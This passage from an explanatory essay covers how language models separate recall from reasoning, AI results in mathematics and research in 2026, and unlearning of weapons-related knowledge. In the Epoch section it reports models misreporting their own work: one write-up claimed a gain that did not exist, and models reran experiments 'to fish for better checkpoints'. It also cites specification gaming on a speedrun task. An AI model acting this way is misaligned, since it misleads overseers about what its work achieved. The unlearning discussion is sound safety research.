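A model also has more layers available for other work if it uses fewer for recall. One language model needed about six layers to understand "Diana, Princess of Wales". At the word "Wales", the first two layers represented only the country, and the sixth represented the princess. The Chinese company DeepSeek designed a component called Engram to look up such phrases instead. It uses the last two or three tokens to find entries in a large table of learned numbers, then adds them to the model's processing. A gate reduces the effect of entries that don't fit the context.

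*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compared two mixture-of-experts models with 26.7 billion parameters each. Both models trained on the same 262 billion tokens and used the same number of parameters for each token. In one model, a lookup table of 5.7 billion parameters replaced some of the experts.

| Test | What it mainly measures | Without table | With table |
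|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Recall of facts | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| TriviaQA | Recall of facts | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| MMLU | Knowledge and reasoning | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | Reasoning about school science | 70.1 | 73.8 |
| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | 50.9 | 55.9 |

The memory table improved reasoning more than it improved recall of facts. The models with and without the table had the same number of parameters, so neither was likely to hold many more facts than the other. The table seems to have helped by doing recognition that the early layers would otherwise have to do, since the fifth layer of the model with the table most resembled roughly the twelfth layer of the model without it. Cheng and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at this size, so a gain of two or three points on a single test could be chance. But the model with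 the table did better on every test in this comparison, and on all but one of the later tests with long prompts.

When Cheng and colleagues switched off the table in the finished model, the model kept 29 to 44 per cent of its scores on factual tests and 81 to 93 per cent on reading comprehension. Most of its factual recall had come to depend on the table. But the table probably stored less of the model's knowledge than these results suggest, because switching it off, like pruning, removes something the model has learned to rely on.

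The result complicates Karpathy's claim that memory gets in the way, because a model with a fast, separate memory reasoned better than one that had to reconstruct familiar phrases in its ordinary layers. Similarly, a chess master who recognises a position at once has more time to analyse it. The problem may be that recall and reasoning compete for the same layers, more than that models remember too much.

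However, memory could not replace the rest of the network. In smaller models with 5.7 billion and 9.9 billion parameters, Cheng and colleagues varied what share of the parameters inactive for any given token went into the table. The models predicted best when that share was 20 to 25 per cent. At about 60 per cent, they did no better than models without a table.

A table also takes fewer computing resources to run than the same number of ordinary parameters. The text alone determines which entries the model needs, so the computer can fetch them in advance from its ordinary memory and leave the scarce memory on its AI chips free. A table of 100 billion parameters slowed an eight-billion-parameter model by only 2.8 per cent. DeepSeek has since used the design in a released model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which, according to *Let the Gate Decide* (2026), has lookup tables at the same two depths as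 the experimental version.

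## Tests that separate recall from reasoning

While building a model, a developer can change its memory with lookup tables or its computation with repeated layers. Researchers who have only the finished model must work from its answers. They can compare its quick answers with its deliberate ones, give it the facts a problem requires, or sort test questions by how much recall and reasoning they require. They can also study how scores on different tests rise and fall together across many models. Each method depends on an assumption about what counts as recall and what counts as reasoning.

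### Quick answers and slow ones

Yang, Gao and Wu (2025), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, had 15 open models answer questions once immediately and once after writing out their reasoning. They used the accuracy of the immediate answers to measure knowledge, and the change in accuracy after written reasoning to measure reasoning.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, a Qwen model with seven billion parameters got 67.8 per cent of questions right when it answered quickly. Reasoning corrected 36.5 per cent of its mistakes, which added 11.8 percentage points to its score, but also made 11.4 per cent of its right answers wrong, which subtracted 7.7 points. The net gain was about four points.

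On average across all the models, reasoning added 19 points in mathematics, 11.5 in physics and 8.6 in chemistry. It made no difference in psychology and sociology, and lowered scores by 1.4 points in history and 3 in political science. We would expect this if history questions mostly depend on facts that a model can't work out.

Yang and colleagues conclude that making a model larger improves its knowledge more than its reasoning. Between the Llama models with one billion and 70 billion parameters, accuracy on quick answers rose from 35.1 to 81.1 per cent, while the gain from reasoning rose only from 0.1 to 1.3 points. But a model that already gets 81 per cent right has few mistakes left to correct. The eight-billion-parameter Llama gained 5.4 points from reasoning, although it corrected about the same share of its mistakes as the largest model (40 per cent against 38) and changed far more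 of its right answers to wrong ones (17 per cent against 7). If the largest model had started from the smaller one's quick-answer accuracy of 60.3 per cent, it would have gained 10.8 points at its own rates, twice the smaller model's gain. So size probably helps reasoning more than the measured gains suggest, mainly by preventing new mistakes.

Training a model to reason had a different effect from making it larger. QwQ, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained for reasoning, scored 77.7 per cent on quick answers, slightly below the 79.5 per cent scored by the ordinary Qwen model of the same size. But it gained 7.9 points from reasoning, compared with 1.5 for the ordinary model.

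Wang and colleagues also found that step-by-step prompting helps mainly with reasoning. It raised scores on reasoning-heavy tests for 14 of the 16 models they studied, and on knowledge-heavy tests for nine, which is too few to show a clear effect.

They also tested whether the right answer could be read from three models' internal activity before the models had written anything. For Qwen2.5-7B, a simple classifier trained on this activity picked the right option on a science quiz more often than a fixed guess did, by 69 percentage points. Its advantage was only 11 points on a mathematics test, presumably because the model had not yet done the calculation. The difference between the other two tests was much smaller, with an advantage of 22 points on biomedical questions and 18 on logic.

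The quick-answer method assumes that a model only recalls when it answers at once and only reasons when it takes longer. But an immediate answer may involve more than recall, because a network can do some reasoning in a single pass, as the chess network that looked ahead two turns seems to do. Experiments on simple factual questions have since shown that models also recall when they take longer.

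### Reasoning as a way of remembering

Reasoning can help a model answer factual questions whose answers can't be worked out, such as what year Mary Engle Pennington entered the US National Inventors Hall of Fame. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) asked three models questions like this with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 20.6 to about 28 per cent on one set of questions and from 45.7 to about 57 per cent on another. Questions that needed several steps did not benefit more than simple ones.

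Gekhman and colleagues found two mechanisms, one of which is extra computation. When they replaced the model's reasoning with the words "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy still rose to 26.2 and 55.4 per cent. A single copy of the phrase helped less, so the length mattered. The network makes another pass for each token, and it can apparently use those passes to keep retrieving the answer. Running the same layers repeatedly did not let small networks store more, but more computation may help a model reach what it has stored. On one set of questions, results got worse with more than about 2,000 tokens of filler.

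The other mechanism is factual priming, in which recalling related facts makes the right one easier to retrieve. Gemini gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal with reasoning off, but when reasoning was on, it listed the kings in order and got the right one. Gekhman and colleagues then took the facts from its reasoning, deleted the statement that gave away the answer, and gave the model the rest with reasoning off. It answered correctly. When they gave it filler of similar length instead, it named the seventh king.

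Priming can also mislead the model when the facts it recalls are false. On the first set of questions, the model was right 41.4 per cent of the time when all the facts in its reasoning were true, and 26.4 per cent when at least one was false. Hard questions probably cause both false facts and wrong answers, but Gekhman and colleagues still found a gap, though a smaller one, when they compared attempts at the same question.

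In much of their evidence, a question counts as answered if any of 100 attempts is right. This rewards varied guessing, especially when the answer is a year. The gains on single attempts don't have this problem, and they are large enough to undermine the subtraction that Yang and colleagues use, which would attribute all of them to reasoning.

Two differences may explain why reasoning helped with facts here but not in history or political science. The earlier tests were multiple-choice, so the models only had to recognise the answer, whereas Gemini had to produce it unaided. Gemini also had special training in long reasoning, which most of the models in the earlier tests lacked.

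### Supplying the facts

Another way to separate recall from reasoning is to give a model the knowledge it needs and see how many errors remain. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a test of this kind, called KRUX, in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*. They had DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, work through science questions. They extracted the general facts from its written reasoning, such as definitions and mechanisms, and put them in the prompt of a much smaller model. They checked the facts from 100 solutions by hand and found none that gave away an answer.

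The table shows scores on the science test GPQA for Qwen2.5-7B and for a version that Li and colleagues trained on worked solutions in mathematics and science. Each model was also tested with facts extracted from its own reasoning.

| Model | With its own facts (%) | With R1's facts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.2 | 47.2 |
| Trained to reason | 40.8 | 54.5 |

R1's facts added about 13 points to the original model's score and 14 to the trained model's. Training added about 7 points with either set of facts. The two gains add up, so each gets the same credit whichever is counted first, unlike in the example where performance was knowledge multiplied by reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B had the same pattern, with larger gains from both.

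Li and colleagues conclude that even models trained to reason are limited by how well they retrieve relevant knowledge from their parameters. This is convincing for models with seven or eight billion parameters, which can't hold many specialised facts. Larger models might gain less from help with recall.

However, R1 selected the relevant facts as well as supplying them. Anyone can see from a chessboard that opposite corners have the same colour, but mentioning this to someone stuck on the domino puzzle gives away most of the proof.

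Li and colleagues tested this possibility with a version of Qwen that they trained only on mathematics. When they quizzed both models on the facts in the mathematics-trained model's reasoning, it scored 73.0 per cent and the original scored 72.3, so it had not learned new science. Those facts helped the original model more than its own facts did, raising its score from 34.2 to 36.9 per cent on GPQA and from 59.0 to 63.7 on MMLU-Pro. Training in mathematics had apparently made the model better at recalling the right facts.

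Some of what KRUX measures as missing knowledge is therefore a failure to see what matters, which many people would call poor reasoning. An experimenter could measure missing knowledge alone by supplying only the facts that the model gets wrong in a quiz.

### Sorting the questions

Researchers can also classify the test questions, without altering the model. In 2025 Rahul Thapa and colleagues trained a classifier to sort the questions in 11 biomedical benchmarks by whether they needed multi-step reasoning or mainly recall. It put 32.8 per cent in the reasoning group. The classifier agreed with human labels about 81 per cent of the time. If it misclassified both kinds of question at the same rate, the true share would be about 22 per cent. A high overall score on these benchmarks is therefore mostly evidence of medical knowledge.

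However, a solver may not answer a question in the way its label suggests. Someone who remembers the domino puzzle, for example, can answer a reasoning question from memory. Li and colleagues therefore criticise Thapa's method for not accounting for what the tested model already knows.

One test used 1,260 science questions, chosen from a set of 15,567 because OpenAI's o3-mini or o4-mini got them wrong with a small amount of reasoning and right with a larger amount. The model had the same knowledge both times, so the extra reasoning should explain the difference. Luck could also explain it, since a model with an even chance of answering a question correctly at either setting would meet this condition a quarter of the time. But GPT-5, which was not used to choose the questions, scored 12.2 points higher on them at high effort than at low effort, compared with a gain of 3.0 points on the full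 set.

Wang and colleagues placed benchmarks on a continuum from retrieval to reasoning. They classed each benchmark as a whole, eight as mainly knowledge and 16 as mainly reasoning, though some, such as GPQA, need a good deal of both. They found that knowledge scores increase more consistently with model size than reasoning scores. This depends partly on which tests are averaged. The Gemma 3 model with 27 billion parameters scored 18 points higher than the one with four billion on a medical test, but only 11 points higher on school mathematics, where the smaller model already scored 81 per cent. On harder competition problems, where the smaller model scored 37 per cent, the difference was 23 points.

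The same study also shows that a model can answer a question by a very different method from the one its label implies. Wang and colleagues replaced the right option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", making that the correct answer. A solver who had worked out the original answer would notice that it was missing. Across six models tested on a mathematics test and a science quiz, accuracy typically fell by about 35 points. When the researchers kept the right answer and added "none of the above" as a wrong option, accuracy fell by about one point. The models must often have been choosing the most plausible option, even on questions meant to require calculation.

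### One general factor or several

Psychologists found a general factor in human intelligence by studying correlations between people's scores on different tests, and researchers can look for one in AI by studying correlations between models' scores on different benchmarks. If knowledge and reasoning varied independently across models, the benchmark scores should form two clusters, one for each.

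Tests mostly do not separate recall from reasoning. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed a public leaderboard from July 2026 and found that every pair of benchmarks correlated positively across the 96 model configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks. The largest factor accounted for 74.5 per cent of the variation that the benchmarks shared, and standard statistical rules supported keeping only that factor. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also found a single general factor, although some tests were still correlated after accounting for it.

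Other analyses found more factors but no clear division between knowledge and reasoning. According to Zhu, *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) found eight factors among 60 models, using a more generous rule for how many to keep. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) cites an analysis whose second dimension is "Claudiness", a profile of strong coding and weak vision and mathematics that is common in Anthropic's Claude models. Small factors can depend on which models are in the sample. For programming tests, *BenchScope* (2026) found that only the first two dimensions reappeared in different subsets of models.

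*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) comes closest to separating knowledge from reasoning. The largest dimension explained 92 per cent of the variation in scores on four benchmarks among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64 per cent after reasoning models arrived. Krakauer tentatively describes the second dimension as "depth of search" against "breadth of recall". But the later group had only four models, and the description fits poorly because school mathematics and programming fell on the recall side.

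Krakauer also subtracted the general factor from five benchmarks and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. With five benchmarks, the subtraction alone would produce an average of about −0.25, so this result doesn't show that specialised abilities trade off against each other. Once we remove what a model's five scores have in common, the remainders must roughly cancel out, so if one is high, others must be low.

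The number of factors can even depend on the scale of the scores. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) found a factor that explained 72 per cent of the shared variation in 19 tasks and seemed to reflect mainly model size. Kearns then adjusted for size and rescaled the scores so that differences near the top and bottom counted for more. On such a scale, going from 98 to 99 per cent counts about as much as going from 50 to 67. The dominant factor split into three, with shares of 41, 36 and 14 per cent. Rescaling alone gave almost the same shares (41, 37 and 14 per cent), so the split came from the new scale rather than the adjustment for size.

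### How training could produce a general factor

Models' scores on recall and reasoning could rise together even if the two abilities had nothing in common. A developer with a larger budget can usually afford more text, more parameters and more training in reasoning, and later models benefit from everyone's improved methods. Similarly, children's vocabulary and running speed both improve between the ages of five and 15, so a factor analysis of children of mixed ages would find that the two go together, although neither causes the other.

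One can test this by comparing models released around the same time. When Zhu removed the effect of release date, the general factor's share fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent. A similar adjustment to Krakauer's five benchmarks reduced the share from 90 to 77 per cent. A large general factor remains, but models released in the same month can still have very different training budgets. Many were also trained on much the same text and for the same popular tests.

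A general factor also covers only the abilities that the benchmarks include. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found a general factor among 156 models, then gave ten recent models tests designed for people. In one test, the player searches boxes for hidden tokens and must avoid boxes already ruled out. Even with a full record of its moves, GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 from images alone, but 0.99 when text described the same situation. People with such a record averaged 0.98. Text-only benchmarks would miss this weakness with images.

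Testing whether improving one ability improves another requires changing a single model, because correlations between models can't show this. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen on mathematics, its science scores rose but its recall of facts barely changed. In people too, abilities share a strong general factor, yet training improves only particular skills.

### Where the assumptions decide

The first three methods all show that recall and reasoning both matter and can improve separately. More time or training for reasoning helps most in mathematics and the physical sciences. Supplying facts helps even models that reason well, and larger models reliably recall more facts. The factor analyses are consistent with this, because two abilities can be separate and still improve together from one model to the next.

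The methods give the most conflicting results on questions that need both specialised facts and several steps, such as those in GPQA. Wang and colleagues class GPQA as a reasoning test, and Krakauer's leftover correlations group it with competition mathematics. In KRUX, however, supplying facts raised GPQA scores about twice as much as training in reasoning did. Much of the conflict is over whether realising which fact a problem needs counts as knowledge or reasoning. It counts as knowledge in KRUX, because the prompt supplies the helpful fact, but as reasoning in the comparison of quick and slow answers, because the model finds the fact only when it has time to think.

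## What AI's new results in mathematics and research reveal

When a model solves a problem that nobody had solved, it can't have memorised the answer, although it may have memorised every method the answer uses. AI models solved many such problems in 2026, including some of the most famous in mathematics. In the same year they largely failed when researchers asked them to invent a better way of training AI.

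### The Unique Games Conjecture

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers, produced by an internal model, on 372 open problems. One paper proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns puzzles that can be pictured as a connected network of dials with, say, 100 settings each. Every link between two dials is a rule that pairs each setting of one with exactly one setting of the other. If some arrangement obeys all the rules, it is easy to find, because the setting of one dial determines all the others and there are only 100 settings to try.

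The conjecture is about networks where the best arrangement obeys almost all the rules, say 99 per cent. It states that if the dials have enough settings, finding an arrangement that obeys even 1 per cent of the rules is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently.

Researchers usually prove that a problem is hard by translating another hard problem into it. In this field, they often encode each setting as a long string of bits, then check the string with a "noise test", which compares two nearby positions. The standard "long code" uses one bit to answer each possible yes-or-no question about the setting, so a dial with ten settings needs 2^10 (1,024) bits.

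In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes messages from his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for many years towards proving the conjecture. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". The noise test was familiar, but the code has a recursive construction and is neither the long code nor the later "short code".

She found it harder to say how else the proof drew on earlier work. The paper cites many previous results but doesn't explain why it can use them when other results seem to rule that out. A computer has checked the proof in Lean, a language for machine-checkable proofs, but almost nobody understood it the day after its release.

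Human experts were also close. Dor Minzer of MIT and two doctoral students had proved a weaker relative of the conjecture, in which up to four settings of one dial can match the same setting of another. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that the three rushed to publish after Minzer heard rumours of OpenAI's proof on 11 September. They posted a 95-page paper three days later. According to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026), their proof also relied on a new error-correcting code.

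The rumours came before their preprint, so the model probably didn't use their code. Two independent efforts seem to have found the same gap in the literature, and each required inventing something to fill it.

### A quarter of the critical strip

Another paper in the October release concerns the Riemann zeta function. The function's zeros in the vertical strip where the real part is between 0 and 1 determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis states that these zeros all lie on the strip's centre line, where the real part is 1/2. Mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros only near the strip's edges, in regions that become thinner with height.

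The model proved that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. By symmetry, the critical strip has none with real part less than 1/8 either, so a quarter of the strip contains no zeros. As a result, the number of primes below *x* differs from the predicted number by at most roughly *x*^(7/8).

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the 199-page proof contains a new sieve, a tool for counting the numbers left after discarding multiples of small primes. But the proof paper describes its contribution as making two existing comparison methods compatible. One commentator they quote thought there was "nothing much" original in it. The number theorist Frank Calegari was more impressed by the conclusion, a strong intermediate result that he said nobody had imagined proving without also proving the Riemann hypothesis.

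These two judgements are compatible. If both methods were already published and experts had not managed to combine them, the difficulty lay in seeing how to adapt them and then working through the details over 199 pages. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis itself.

### The attack on HAWK

In July Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a weakness in HAWK, a method for signing digital messages designed to withstand quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review, but nobody had deployed it. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, the attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Mythos took about 60 hours to find, develop and verify the attack, at a cost of roughly $100,000.

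Mythos began with a long review of published research. Earlier work had proved that a certain kind of hidden symmetry would make an attack possible, but had not shown whether anyone could find one in HAWK. Mythos found one after one of its agents rejected the idea as infeasible and another made it work. The person supervising them was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly gave advice on things like keeping track of ideas, so nearly all the specialist knowledge came from the model and the papers it read.

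The cryptographer Matthew Green (2026), in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results*, wrote that the attack on HAWK extends well-known tools and invents no fundamentally new mathematics. He thought it came from applying those tools more thoroughly. HAWK is therefore the clearest of the three cases in which the knowledge was already available but no one had done the work of applying it thoroughly enough.

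Anthropic also published the reasoning behind a second result, a faster attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Mythos read what earlier agents had found, proposed and rejected several ideas, then found one that worked and tested it with mathematics and computation. It used knowledge to guide its search, much as a chess player does when analyzing a position.

Stored knowledge hindered the model at first, apparently because it had learned the experts' pessimism along with their methods. Early runs ended with the conclusion that there was nothing easy to find in the most studied cipher in existence, and the model made progress only after a researcher insisted that it look for new ideas.

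### New combinations and new ideas

Mathematicians who recognised their own work in the October papers often described seeing a familiar method used in an unfamiliar setting. Roman Sauer told Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) about a trick of his from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over time, that replaces a smooth geometric space with a more flexible object. He had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, which Hannah Alpert extended in a later paper. He found the trick and both papers in the solutions to two problems that he thought "could not be farther apart", and he called the solutions deeply creative.

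A result from May was similar. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A ten-by-ten grid, for example, has 100 points and 180 such pairs. He conjectured that for large numbers of points, the number of pairs can grow only slightly faster than the number of points. An OpenAI model found a counterexample that, according to Quanta Magazine (2026), used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics.

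People improved the model's result within weeks. In *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, Aaronson describes how the model's counterexample inspired people to build one to a different conjecture, almost entirely by themselves. An idea that experts can reuse so quickly must have been within their reach, even though none of them had thought of it.

A model might be good at combining techniques because it knows so many. A mathematician who knows 1,000 techniques can form about half a million pairs of them. A model that knows 100,000 can form about 5 billion, or 10,000 times as many. But almost all of those pairs are useless, so broad knowledge also makes the search much larger. A model benefits only if it can quickly tell which combinations are worth pursuing, the same judgement that lets a chess master consider three moves instead of 35.

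Other results depart further from the literature. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. They had hoped to settle the same question for fractions by finding a particular type of formula that picks out the whole numbers among the fractions, but nobody could find one. Leech and colleagues report that the model's proof doesn't use such a formula and relies instead on two other new results from the same release. Aaronson lists a faster method of multiplying matrices that takes a completely different approach from the previous record, and a theorem about quantum computers that is the opposite of what most experts expected.

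These accounts don't show that models only recombine known ideas, or that they routinely invent new ones. Most of mathematicians' new ideas also turn out to be adaptations of old ones when someone traces their history. A finished paper doesn't show how its author found the idea, and OpenAI released prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of its results. The papers show that knowing the methods wasn't enough by itself, since experts knew the same methods and had not solved the problems.

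### Whether AI mainly finds counterexamples

Some of the earliest successes suggested that models were good mainly at disproving conjectures. A machine can search for counterexamples by generating candidates and testing them, and it needs only one to disprove a conjecture. In July Claude Fable 5 found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about when a system of polynomials can be reversed. Others had verified it by the next morning, according to Fortune (2026).

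The later results don't fit this view. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any one year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results and about a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found almost the same proportion in OpenAI's release, where 78 of the 372 results (21 per cent) were counterexamples.

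These counts show that AI doesn't succeed only by trying examples until one breaks a conjecture. They can't measure how much each result depended on search, because finding a proof also involves trying steps and abandoning most of them, and a counterexample can require a good deal of theory, as the one to Erdős's conjecture did.

Counts of successes also leave out failures. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to its model and released results on 372, or 9 per cent. It classed 63 per cent of those as full solutions, or about 6 per cent of the problems posed. It soon withdrew three proofs and repaired 14. Leech and colleagues put the typical cost of a result very roughly at $100 to $1,000. If each failure cost as much as a success, the cost per released result, including failures, was about $1,100 to $11,000.

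OpenAI gave less information about an earlier set of results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026). Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noted that the company gave a cost of under $2,000 for each of the ten results but not the number of failed attempts. Zvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quoted OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying the company had tried other major problems without success.

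### A training method the models had not seen

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI, a research group, tested whether two models could make a discovery in AI research. Epoch chose a recent paper by human researchers that the models had not seen. The paper introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method in which a model learns from its own previous mistakes. Epoch gave each model 3,000 hours of computing time on graphics processors, without internet access, and asked for a new training method that would beat a strong existing one.

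GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain once its much slower training is taken into account, or 35 per cent on a more generous assessment. Most of this improvement seems to have come from copying methods the model already knew. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance, although the model's write-up reported that it did.

Both models also reran nearly identical experiments and reported favourable results. If identical runs differ by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will be about 1.5 points above the average, so a useless method will appear to work. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it was rerunning experiments "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

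While Epoch was finishing the study, developers released models trained on more recent text, which probably included the SDPO paper. This comes close to a natural experiment, because only some models had learned the method in training, and Epoch hadn't chosen which ones. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory. It also searched the code it had been given for the name "SDPO." If nothing else had changed, the improvement would show the value of one piece of stored knowledge.

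However, the newer models were probably also better at programming, planning and interpreting experiments. To separate these skills from knowledge of the method, a researcher would need to test an older and a newer model, each with and without that knowledge. Epoch had no newer model without it. Testing both generations on a paper neither had seen would show how much general ability had improved, and a researcher could then reasonably attribute the rest of Astra's advantage to knowledge.

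Epoch avoided this problem in one comparison by giving Fable 5 the text of the original paper, so that only the model's information changed. Fable 5 still couldn't match the paper's result. Fable 5.1, which apparently remembered the method, tried to implement it and gave up after several experiments went badly. A person who knew that the method had worked for its inventors might have suspected a mistake in the code. Both models therefore needed something beyond the main idea to make the method work.

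### Research judged by the original authors

Epoch's task had a numerical target, but much research begins without one. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers and had the researchers who wrote those papers judge the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers rejected both of the agents' papers. A second model in a different software set-up failed in similar ways.

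The study came from CRUX, an evaluation project at Princeton. According to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), the study's coauthors recorded their predictions before the runs, which makes the results harder to explain away. The original authors understood the questions better than any other reviewer could, but they had spent months on their own answers and may have judged a different approach harshly. The study also covered only two questions, which is a very small sample.

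### Why mathematics went better

Part of the contrast may come from how people chose the cases. OpenAI's model produced releasable results on 9 per cent of the problems it tried. At that rate, it would fail on all three of any three randomly chosen problems about 75 per cent of the time. Epoch, Kirgis and colleagues together tested three research questions, so a string of failures is not surprising. But specialists had failed for decades to solve many of OpenAI's problems, while SDPO was one good paper in a fast-moving field. On problems of similar difficulty, models would probably still have done better in mathematics.

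Fable 5 found the Jacobian counterexample but got nowhere in Epoch's test, so the models that succeeded in mathematics were not simply more capable overall. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that it also set a record on an AI research task with a clear measure. The task was to train a network to recognise small images with 94 per cent accuracy as quickly as possible on one graphics processor. Each run takes only seconds, so a model can test hundreds of changes in an hour. As the title suggests, the model also exploited gaps in the rules, which is a risk whenever a measure replaces a person's judgement.

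This is good evidence that easy checking matters, because it compares the same model on two tasks in the same field. Easy checks help during training too, as they did in chess self-play. But a model doesn't always need an outside check. Only 42 per cent of the results in OpenAI's release came with a complete Lean proof. Mythos found its attack on weakened AES in a week, while two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. In mathematics a model can often catch a mistake by rereading its argument, but rereading won't show whether a new training method works.

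A related problem is that experiments take computing time, and a researcher who can run only a few long ones can't easily tell a small improvement from luck. Still, more computing time might not have helped much. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that compute was not the bottleneck for the research agents it studied. Fable 5 and Sol also used some of their computing time to repeat runs to get lucky scores, so they were not simply short of experiments.

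AI research has an enormous literature, so the amount of written knowledge can't explain the difference, but its completeness might. A published proof is supposed to contain every step a reader needs, and it remains true, so a model can build on a theorem from 1950 without proving it again. A paper about a training method usually leaves out most failed attempts and many of the small choices that made the method work. People who built expert systems had the same trouble with chemists, who forgot to mention complications they handled every day.

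Fable 5 failed even though it had the SDPO paper, which fits this explanation, but poor judgement would explain the failure equally well. The model may have had all the information it needed and misread its experiments. Researchers could test this by giving the same model the inventors' notes, including the settings they tried and abandoned. If it then matched the inventors' result, it had mainly lacked unwritten knowledge. If it still gave up after a few bad runs, more knowledge of this kind would not be enough.

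## Removing dangerous knowledge from a model

If a model can fail at research because it lacks some piece of knowledge, a developer might stop it from helping with a weapon by taking the relevant knowledge away. The argument for doing this has three premises:

1. The dangerous ability depends on specific knowledge.
2. Developers can remove that knowledge without much damage to the model's other abilities.
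3. The model can't rebuild the knowledge by reasoning from what it still knows, or get it from somewhere else.

If capability is mostly general reasoning, all three premises are doubtful. The first fails if there is no specific knowledge to remove, which may be the case. The second fails because a developer could try to remove the reasoning instead, but the model needs it for everything else. The third is doubtful because a model that reasons well enough may work out what it has lost. If capability is mostly stored facts, the first two premises seem much safer, though the model may still be able to look the facts up.

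### The WMDP benchmark

Researchers usually measure removal with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. According to *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), it has about 1,270 questions on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. The questions cover knowledge that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. A developer wants a model's WMDP score to fall towards 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing among four answers, while its score on a general test such as MMLU stays the same.

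O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always picking the longest answer gets 46 per cent of the biology questions right. They therefore also used a subset of 868 questions that excludes those other models could guess from the answer choices alone. Even these questions mainly test recall, so a low score is evidence that a model can't produce certain facts, but it doesn't show that the model couldn't help with a dangerous project.

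### Changing a finished model

Unlearning, which changes a model after training, is the approach that takes the least compute. The method published with WMDP, called representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), works on activations, the numbers that represent a piece of text as it passes through the network. RMU trains the model to push its activations for hazardous text towards a random direction at certain layers, so that later layers receive little usable information. It also trains the model to keep its activations for harmless text close to the original ones.

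Other methods work on the model's output. Gradient difference trains a model to predict hazardous text badly and harmless text well. Maximising entropy trains it to treat all possible next words as equally likely when the text is hazardous.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tried to remove multiplication and division from small models while keeping addition and subtraction. After unlearning with RMU, a model got 6.8 per cent of multiplication and division problems right, but only 62 per cent of addition and subtraction problems. Maximising entropy worked better, giving scores of 1.3 and 80 per cent respectively. The four operations presumably share many of the same mechanisms, so this is a hard case for the second premise.

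Unlearning may also work for one phrasing of a question and fail for another. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) cites evidence of this, and of damage to knowledge logically connected to the target. Developers can't list every phrasing in advance. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) avoids the problem by specifying only what the model should keep and removing everything else. That could suit a model with a narrow job, but nobody could easily list everything a general assistant should know.

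### Whether the knowledge has gone

The main objection to unlearning is that the knowledge often comes back after a little further training, which suggests that it was still there. Quick relearning doesn't prove this by itself, because a capable model may learn any new subject quickly. The right comparison is with how quickly a model that never had the knowledge learns it.

Lee and colleagues made that comparison with two networks of the same design, one trained on English and Korean and the other only on English. They then trained the bilingual network to copy the English-only network's outputs in both languages, until their outputs were almost indistinguishable. The bilingual network seemed to have forgotten Korean. But when they trained both networks on Korean text, it relearned the language much faster than the English-only network learned it. Much of its knowledge of Korean must have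 survived in its parameters without affecting its outputs.

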